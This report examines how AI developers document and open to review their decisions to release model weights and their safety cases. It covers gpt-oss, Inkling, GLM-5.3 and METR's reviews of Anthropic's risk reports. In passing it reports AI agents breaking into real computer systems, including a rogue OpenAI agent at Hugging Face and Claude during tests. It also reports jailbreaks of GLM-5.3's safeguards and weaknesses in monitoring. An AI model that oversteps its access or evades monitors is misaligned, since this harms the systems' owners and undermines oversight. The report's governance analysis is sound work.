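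Work on developers' own decisions is at an earlier stage. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a permanent ledger that would link public contributions to the changes they caused in an AI system. BigCode could have used one to show whether objections to its opt-out policy affected the policy. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites another proposal for audit trails that combine technical and governance events throughout a language model's life.

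No major AI developer appears to publish a tamper-evident log of its own decisions. Anthropic comes closest, but it seals its security findings, not its roadmap updates or release approvals. Such a log would be technically easy to produce, at least for releases. A developer that already signs its models could put the release decision in the same folder as the weights and sign them together, which would tie the approval to that exact version of the model. A decision to withhold a model needs a separate log, because the developer publishes no weights to sign alongside it.

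## How should a decision to release weights be documented?

Readers need enough detail to judge a decision to release weights, and a signed approval stored with the weights would show only that the developer made the decision. Releasing weights deserves a fuller record than most decisions because it is irreversible. After the release, the developer can no longer add a filter when it discovers a problem, or cut off a user who is planning a cyberattack. People who download the weights can also train the model further, which may remove its safeguards or give it new abilities. The developer therefore has to gather its evidence before the release, and to test what others could turn the model into as well as how it behaves as published.

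### What the record should contain

A release record can follow the general template for decision records, but eight items matter most:

- The question the developer asked. "Could this model help someone make a biological weapon?" and "Would it help more than the models people can already download?" may have different answers, and a developer could pick whichever favours release.
- The tests and their limits, including which version of the model the testers used and what they left out.
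- The threshold, meaning the result that would have stopped the release, written down before the tests.
- The alternatives, such as publishing only a smaller model, offering access through the company's own servers, or letting vetted security teams use the model first.
- The advice outsiders gave, including the advice the developer rejected and its reasons.
- The person who made the final decision. A committee that reviews safety tests may have no power to stop a release.
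- Any dissent, from staff or outside reviewers.
- Plans for after the release, such as watching for misuse, warning the people at risk and holding back the next model.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried one of the alternatives, a staged release, in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers outside the company had trained and published a similar model.

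Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI nine months to look for misuse while other researchers studied the smaller versions. OpenAI had promised in February to discuss its approach publicly again within six months, and it did. But it had not said how much misuse would make it stop the release, so outsiders could not tell whether any likely evidence would have changed the outcome.

### OpenAI's record for gpt-oss

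OpenAI published much more about gpt-oss, the pair of models it released in August 2025 after two postponements. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the larger model. The first was whether an attacker could train it to reach the "High" capability level of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

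To answer the first question, OpenAI studied the worst case by making private versions of the model that were as dangerous as its researchers could make them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). If OpenAI's researchers could not get the model to High using the company's best training software, few attackers could.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions fell short of High. In cybersecurity, no model completed any of five simulated attacks on a network, even with hints. The biological results were closer:

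- On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none matched the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- On ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in published lab procedures, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.
- On a new test using unpublished procedures, every model scored below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%.

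The verdict therefore depended on which tests counted and which expert score a model had to beat.

On the second question, OpenAI found that at least one existing open model performed nearly as well as the private versions on most of the biological tests, and concluded that the release was unlikely to be a significant advance.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outsiders to criticise its methods: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI later explained that it chose a review of methods because repeating the tests would have taken so many resources.

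According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high urgency. It gave its reasons for declining the other three:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining it |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best | It had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from a full rerun |
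| Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test gave a safety signal that the others did not |
| Check how far an open model could help with tasks that closed models refuse | Closed models had seldom refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little |

This is the most useful part of the record, because a reader with some expertise can judge each reason. But OpenAI declined 11 recommendations, and the card gives reasons for only three of them.

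METR (2025) published its own account eleven weeks after the release. METR had made 17 of the recommendations and classed six as high urgency. It understood OpenAI to have counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference is probably a recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, while METR considers it only partly addressed.

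The counts of high-urgency recommendations are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. Even if all five were high-urgency, adding them to METR's six gives 11, but OpenAI reports 12. Some recommendations may have overlapped, or the two organisations may have counted them differently. A numbered list showing who made each recommendation and what happened to it would have prevented the confusion.

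The recommendation about criteria was probably the most important. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test alone could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI replied that it classifies models through "a holistic process". When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Staff who know secret thresholds may still follow them, but outsiders can't check whether the thresholds have changed. OpenAI could have published a salted hash of the thresholds before testing and shown METR the text afterwards.

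The review was also narrow. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what might happen if a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that this did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. The edit removed a mention, in METR's discussion of the criteria for High, of differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore can't see how the two versions differ on the point METR and OpenAI disagreed about.

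### Thinking Machines' record for Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model offered no material help to wrongdoers beyond what other open-weight models already provided. The company gave fuller reasons 16 days later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which describes three kinds of testing.

The first was internal. The company tested what Inkling knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether it could apply that knowledge, then tested for a broad range of other misuse. It also tried harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that resembled them, in 17 languages using text, images and audio. It reports results similar to those of other open-weight models.

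Second, four outside organisations had early access, each to examine a different danger:

- Scale AI tested general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, for example about self-harm.
- FAR.AI tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
- Apollo Research tested whether the model might scheme against its users or sabotage their work.

Third, the company fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss. It based its conclusion on all three kinds of evidence.

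Thinking Machines also recognised that a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals. Because Inkling accepts images and sound and is easy to customise, the company considered whether it would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. This is a sensible addition, since a dangerous ability poses more risk when more people can use it.

The safety scores in the model card are little help in checking the conclusion. They come from two benchmarks that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Inkling does fairly well on them, scoring 78% on one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away, so the case for release depends on what Inkling can do without refusals. The company tested versions with refusals suppressed, but the card doesn't include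 their scores.

Compared with the list above, the two records look like this:

| Item | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker get it to High? Does it advance open models' biological capabilities? | Does it add material risk to what open models already pose? |
| Tests and limits | Detailed scores, with many limits stated | Three kinds of test; no dangerous-capability scores in the model card |
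| Threshold | High, without a public rule for reaching it | "Material" uplift, which the model card doesn't define |
| Alternatives | **None** | Staged access, discussed as a general principle |
| Outside advice | Totals, main changes and three reasons for declining | Four testers and their subjects; no recommendations in the model card |
| Decider | An internal group reviewed the tests; **nobody named for the release** | **Nobody named in the model card** |
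| Dissent | **None in the card**; METR later described one disagreement | **None in the model card** |
| Plans after release | Advice to developers on adding safeguards | Advice to developers on adding filters; lessons to inform later releases |

OpenAI's card lists more than 100 contributors in alphabetical order, so protecting staff from publicity does not explain why it doesn't name who decided to release the weights. Both records give developers advice that is useful to a company building a chatbot, but an attacker will ignore it.

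### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so their release decisions have the widest effects. The best-documented recent example is the June 2026 release of GLM-5.2 by Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had reported no cyber test results of its own.

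Z.ai disclosed more about the next version, GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced the model, published its cyber scores and said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected security partners would use the model first. Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release (Baptista and Chen, 2026). If Wagner is right, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had never done so, although they may have tested their models privately.

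Z.ai also acknowledged that only one of its three layers of protection, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, would still work once the weights were public, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. The other two were a filter on incoming requests and a check on the purpose of a task while the model was working. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

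Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, contains many capability scores but no results from the two-week assessment and no reasons for going ahead. Readers can't learn what the security partners found, or whether any finding could have stopped the release. Z.ai had announced the approximate release date before the assessment was complete. Thinking Machines similarly promised to release the weights of Inkling-Small, a lighter model, "after testing", according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released them 15 days later. Tests can still matter after a release is announced, and OpenAI did postpone gpt-oss, but a developer that announces a release before finishing its tests has an even stronger reason to publish its threshold.

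The documentation should also explain earlier decisions about training. Z.ai calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both could be true, because a company can train for a skill and still be surprised by the result. A decision record from the start of that training would show what Z.ai was aiming for and whether anyone had considered how the training would affect the release.

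### Anthropic's criticism of GLM-5.3

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, on 29 September. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, though it could also help defenders. Securities Times reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted organisations in April.

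Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Z.ai's own scores show a large improvement. The comparison of safeguards probably reflects how the companies distribute their models as well as how carefully they trained them, because Anthropic can keep every layer of protection running on its own servers.

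Securities Times covered the analysis the next day without a reply from Z.ai. Alongside the criticism, it reported the company's August statement about the three layers and its later announcement that 100 security organisations were using GLM models in their products and work. Z.ai and Anthropic largely agree that most of the protection disappears when the weights become public. A release record could have shown whether Z.ai expected people to get past the remaining protection so easily and judged the benefits to be worth it, which is still unknown.

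### Can small marginal risks add up?

Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk, and OpenAI used the idea for its second question. The reasoning is strong for a single release. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities, withholding another one deprives honest users without stopping attackers. A developer that ignored existing models might also withhold a relatively safe model while people kept using a more dangerous one.

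The difficulty comes when many developers apply the same rule in turn. Suppose each may publish a model that adds up to 5% to the level of risk that people have already accepted. After ten releases, each at the limit, the level would be:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Risk would have risen by about 63%, although nobody added more than 5%. This is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the risk so precisely and real releases may not compound this way. An attacker needs only one good model, so a tenth model with the same abilities might add almost no risk.

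Test scores do show how quickly the basis for comparison can move. The table gives the scores Z.ai reported on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Gain over the model above | Gain over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24.4 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |

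CAISI also measured about 32% for Kimi K3. The scores measure capability rather than risk, but a developer that compared GLM-5.3 only with Kimi K3 would have missed about a quarter of the rise since June.

GLM-5.3's gain over Kimi K3 was also large, so Z.ai would have had trouble defending the release on the grounds that it added little. But a later developer with an equally capable model could compare it with GLM-5.3 and truthfully report that it adds little. The least cautious developer can therefore set the standard for all the others.

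The models available for comparison also changed, on a smaller scale, while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. SecureBio found that the privately trained version generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available. Before OpenAI had finished, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI tested itself and found competitive with its own model. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a month earlier, the same weights might have counted as an advance. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the change, because nobody could have noticed it otherwise.

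A release can also help other developers build their next models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of Inkling's training. A pre-release test of Kimi K2.5's own abilities could not have measured that effect.

Defenders of marginal-risk assessment can reply that open models will improve whatever any one developer does. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Defences also improve as software companies fix flaws and security teams learn to use the new models. Thinking Machines argues that this may make a model that is too risky to publish today safe to publish later. A rise in capability is therefore weak evidence of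 an equal rise in danger.

These are good points, but a developer that relies on them should record the evidence. To expose any drift, its record would need to:

- name the models used for comparison, with their versions and dates;
- treat all the models alike, or explain the effect of any difference (OpenAI compared its privately trained versions with rivals that it had not trained in the same way, which probably exaggerated the risk added by gpt-oss);
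- report the change since a fixed date as well as since the latest release, using the same tests;
- state an absolute limit that doesn't rise when someone else publishes a stronger model;
- give evidence of better defences if the decision depends on them.

In the illustration, a limit of 5% above a fixed starting point would keep the total rise to 5%, however many models followed. OpenAI's approach comes closest to this because High is supposed to be an absolute level, but without published criteria outsiders can't confirm that it has stayed the same. No developer is well placed to track the whole series of releases. AISI or CAISI could if developers published comparable records.

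### The cases for wider release and for caution

The case for wider release starts from the fact that powerful open models already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises the argument that bad people will get them regardless, so good people need them for defence. There is some evidence of defensive use. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have such tools too, instead of depending on a few closed companies to select them for access.

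Hedlin adds that if the United States abandoned open weights, other countries would use Chinese models that might be more dangerous. American developers could instead build safer open models and share their methods, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. OpenAI cites health care as a use for open models in places where cost and privacy rule out a commercial service. Thinking Machines fears that without strong open models, only a few labs will know how to train and run advanced AI.

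The case for caution is that attackers may gain more than defenders from a release that nobody can reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses biology as the main example in a July post for the company. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Defenders may fare better in cybersecurity, since a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but many organisations are slow to install the fix. A release record should therefore assess biology and cybersecurity separately instead of giving one verdict on whether openness helps defence.

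Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the industry letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei writes that the company has never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. Amodei accepts that this would work only if China took part. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspect that closer scrutiny of open models would protect the largest companies from competition. Given who would benefit, this suspicion is reasonable, and it would be easier to check if the thresholds and results of any mandatory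 tests were published.

The two sides are closer than the public argument suggests. Thinking Machines, which publishes its weights, also rejects indiscriminate release and proposes widening access in stages as evidence accumulates. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long each stage should last. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those organisations had a head start of about four months before GLM-5.3's weights became public, while Z.ai gave its own partners two weeks. Two weeks may have been enough if others had already found the worst flaws, or far too short if the partners were still finding new ones at release. Z.ai could have settled this by publishing the number of serious flaws its partners found each week and how many of them the software's maintainers had fixed.

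## What do outside reviewers learn from internal records that the public does not?

Z.ai could have published how many serious flaws its partners found, but a list of the unfixed ones would have helped attackers. Many decision records contain both kinds of information. A developer can handle this by showing the full record to an outside reviewer, who keeps the details confidential and publishes a judgement. Readers then rely on the reviewer's word as well as the developer's, so the terms of the review matter a great deal:

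| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Independent choice of reviewer | The developer picks a sympathetic one, or drops a critical one |
| Payment that doesn't depend on the verdict | The reviewer softens criticism to keep the work |
| A scope that covers the real decision | The reviewer answers an easier question |
| Access to staff | The reviewer sees only what somebody chose to write down |
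| The right to publish | The developer buries a bad verdict |
| Limits on redaction | The verdict survives but the evidence for it disappears |

METR's review of gpt-oss was too narrow, because OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights at all. METR has since reviewed several risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's and Anthropic's documents give the fullest picture so far of what a reviewer can learn.

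### Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk was low

A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the rating in February was "very low". The report also contained some embarrassing disclosures, apparently including the one in that headline.

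The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims. The main steps are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
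4. If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic is less sure of this for misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive.

The "very unlikely" in step 3 is a stronger claim than any single piece of evidence supports. Anthropic says that its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, its examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests each make hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

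Combining the checks is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such misalignment had a 50% prior probability and that each of four checks had a one-in-three chance of missing it. If the checks were independent and all four found nothing, the probability would fall to 1 in 82. If they shared a blind spot and always failed together, it would still be 1 in 4. Anthropic lists one possible blind spot among the report's limitations: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

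### METR's review of the argument

METR published its review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

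This position is much less secure than Anthropic's, although the rating is the same. A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and the company would then have to rely on the safeguards and tests that METR found less convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore probably have overrated the monitoring.

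There may have been a legitimate reason for the omission. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse and commercially sensitive text of too little public benefit. An example of failed monitoring could increase the risk of misuse by showing someone how to evade the monitor. But a company that wanted to hide bad news to protect its reputation would remove the same example. In the pilot, Anthropic let METR read the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate, a useful check because the public can't judge this itself.

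Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

METR had received more help with some earlier reviews. For the 2025 pilot, it had an internal review, written answers and interviews with staff as well as the unredacted report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

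A reviewer who reads only the company's account will inherit its mistakes. Two cases from 2026 show how easily these arise:

- Anthropic's February risk report drew on a staff survey about whether AI could automate research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to say much about risk.
- In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it says that it discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

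In the second case, the review was useful before METR had read anything, because Anthropic reexamined its own records to prepare for it.

Anthropic conceded part of METR's criticism in the August report, which lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also planned revisions to the February report after METR criticized it. METR published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the first, so the original problems would stay on record after Anthropic corrected them.

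### More access and more redactions

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a deeper form of review, in which a METR team gets "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this because it can't publish all its safety evidence, some of which would help malicious people and some of which is commercially sensitive. A Japanese news editor, 春夏冬 (2026), reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six people, with company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The announcement addresses the narrow basis of the misalignment review, though it came five days before that review and so isn't a reply to it.

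METR published its first results on 5 November, after examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress could leave less time to make each model safe. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

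The lack of redactions in METR's October review doesn't show that Anthropic was more open then, because a reviewer who sees little has little to redact. Readers learn more from knowing whether the missing evidence affected the conclusions. METR had the right to disclose this, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't assume that another expert would have reached the same verdict.

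The unredacted text shows that the public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

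Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate of 1.97, but that is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely. The statement left out this uncertainty, which was the most useful information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

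In these four reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall view of the risk every time:

| Review and subject | What METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by the model | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that risk was low |
| May 2026: automated research | Report and some non-public material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
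| 20 October 2026: misalignment | Internal report only | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because of limited capabilities |
| 5 November 2026: automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought the warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. People who read only the public version of a risk report therefore have more reason to be cautious about its reasoning than about its headline rating. METR's agreement is also not an endorsement of the company's safeguards.

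### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end METR's access at any time.

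People also move between Anthropic and METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving the company to join METR. A former insider knows where to look and can recognise evasive answers, but may also share the company's assumptions or be reluctant to criticise friends.

METR's published work suggests that Anthropic has not captured it as a reviewer. METR has called one section of a risk report inadequate and another "far from adequate", and it published the miscounted survey answer. But it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use, which would be a much harder test of its independence. Gyges's argument is stronger on power than on motive, because METR needs Anthropic's permission for access, however honest METR's staff are.

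Anthropic could reduce this dependence by letting someone else choose the reviewer. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to keep it to its public mission, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Using several reviewers would also help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

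### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A reviewer also depends on staff who are willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October and linked them to an alleged leak of confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

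ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

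Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited the handling of information as the reason. OpenAI did not identify the information or the policy in its statement, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone broke a reasonable rule. Korbak's account also doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed the other two.

The researchers also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because staff who are unsure what they are allowed to say may decide to say nothing. Their silence would badly weaken a review. A reviewer can use hashes to verify that nobody has altered a log, but needs employees to point out meetings that were never logged or objections that a manager left out. An engineer who is free to talk may also explain that a reviewer's written question was the wrong one, even if managers have prepared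 a polished answer to it.

Before a review starts, the developer and the reviewer could agree in writing on what employees may share and through which channels, so that secrets are protected and staff don't have to guess. The developer could also promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith. If it refuses a request for a document or an interview, the reviewer should be able to disclose the refusal publicly.

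### Proposals for auditing AI companies

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its founding idea, according to Fortune (2026), is that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that tries to make outside audits effective and universal. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, and that it hopes insurers and business customers will demand audits if governments don't require them. The employee donations raise a milder version of the question Gyges asks about METR.

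In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and coauthors from dozens of organisations define auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited system audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

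Readers could use levels such as AAL-4 to judge how far to trust a favourable verdict. METR's misalignment review depended on one document supplied by the company, so it could offer little protection against deception. METR's newer access is closer to continuous, but its team has six people and Anthropic can dismiss them, so the arrangement is still far from AAL-4.

Financial audit is the obvious model for outside review. A listed company must have its accounts audited. Its auditor applies established accounting standards and can check a bank balance with the bank. Formal rules also govern conflicts of interest, though the company normally pays its auditor, which METR doesn't allow. Those rules haven't always worked. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001.

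Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk about "auditing" AI risk. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, because two competent experts could read Anthropic's evidence and honestly disagree about the risk, whereas an accountant's mistake about a bank balance can be proved.

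The objection is much weaker against auditing decisions. A reviewer doesn't need a science of misalignment to establish who approved a release, whether the developer set the threshold before it had the test results, or whether a survey summary matches the answers. METR found the miscounted response through ordinary audit work. An auditor could give firm findings on such questions and present its view of the overall risk separately, as expert opinion.

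### Have open-weight developers allowed the same access?

Meta and OpenAI, which both publish some of their models' weights, have come closest to opening their release decisions to outside review. They joined Anthropic and Google in a pilot that began in February 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. The pilot went well beyond testing a finished product, but it examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, not the companies' reasons for releasing or withholding weights.

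Other open-weight developers have mostly given outsiders access to models. Thinking Machines invited four organisations to test Inkling, and Z.ai gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. No open-weight developer appears to have let a reviewer read the internal discussion behind a release decision, question the people who took part, and publish a finding on whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

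Such a review would be small compared with METR's work at Anthropic, since a single release might involve a few dozen documents and a handful of interviews. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 would be a good subject. A reviewer could read what Meta's leaders wrote to one another that month and report whether they were more worried about safety or about competitors, without revealing any technical advances that Meta may have wanted to protect.

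## Which records does the law require, and who may see them?

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, but it can't refuse a regulator a document that the law requires. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require some records from AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act will from 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, whether a developer is covered depends partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

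### The European Union's technical documentation

Part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only play chess would not count, however much compute its training took.

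The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, gives four main duties to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market:

- Write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
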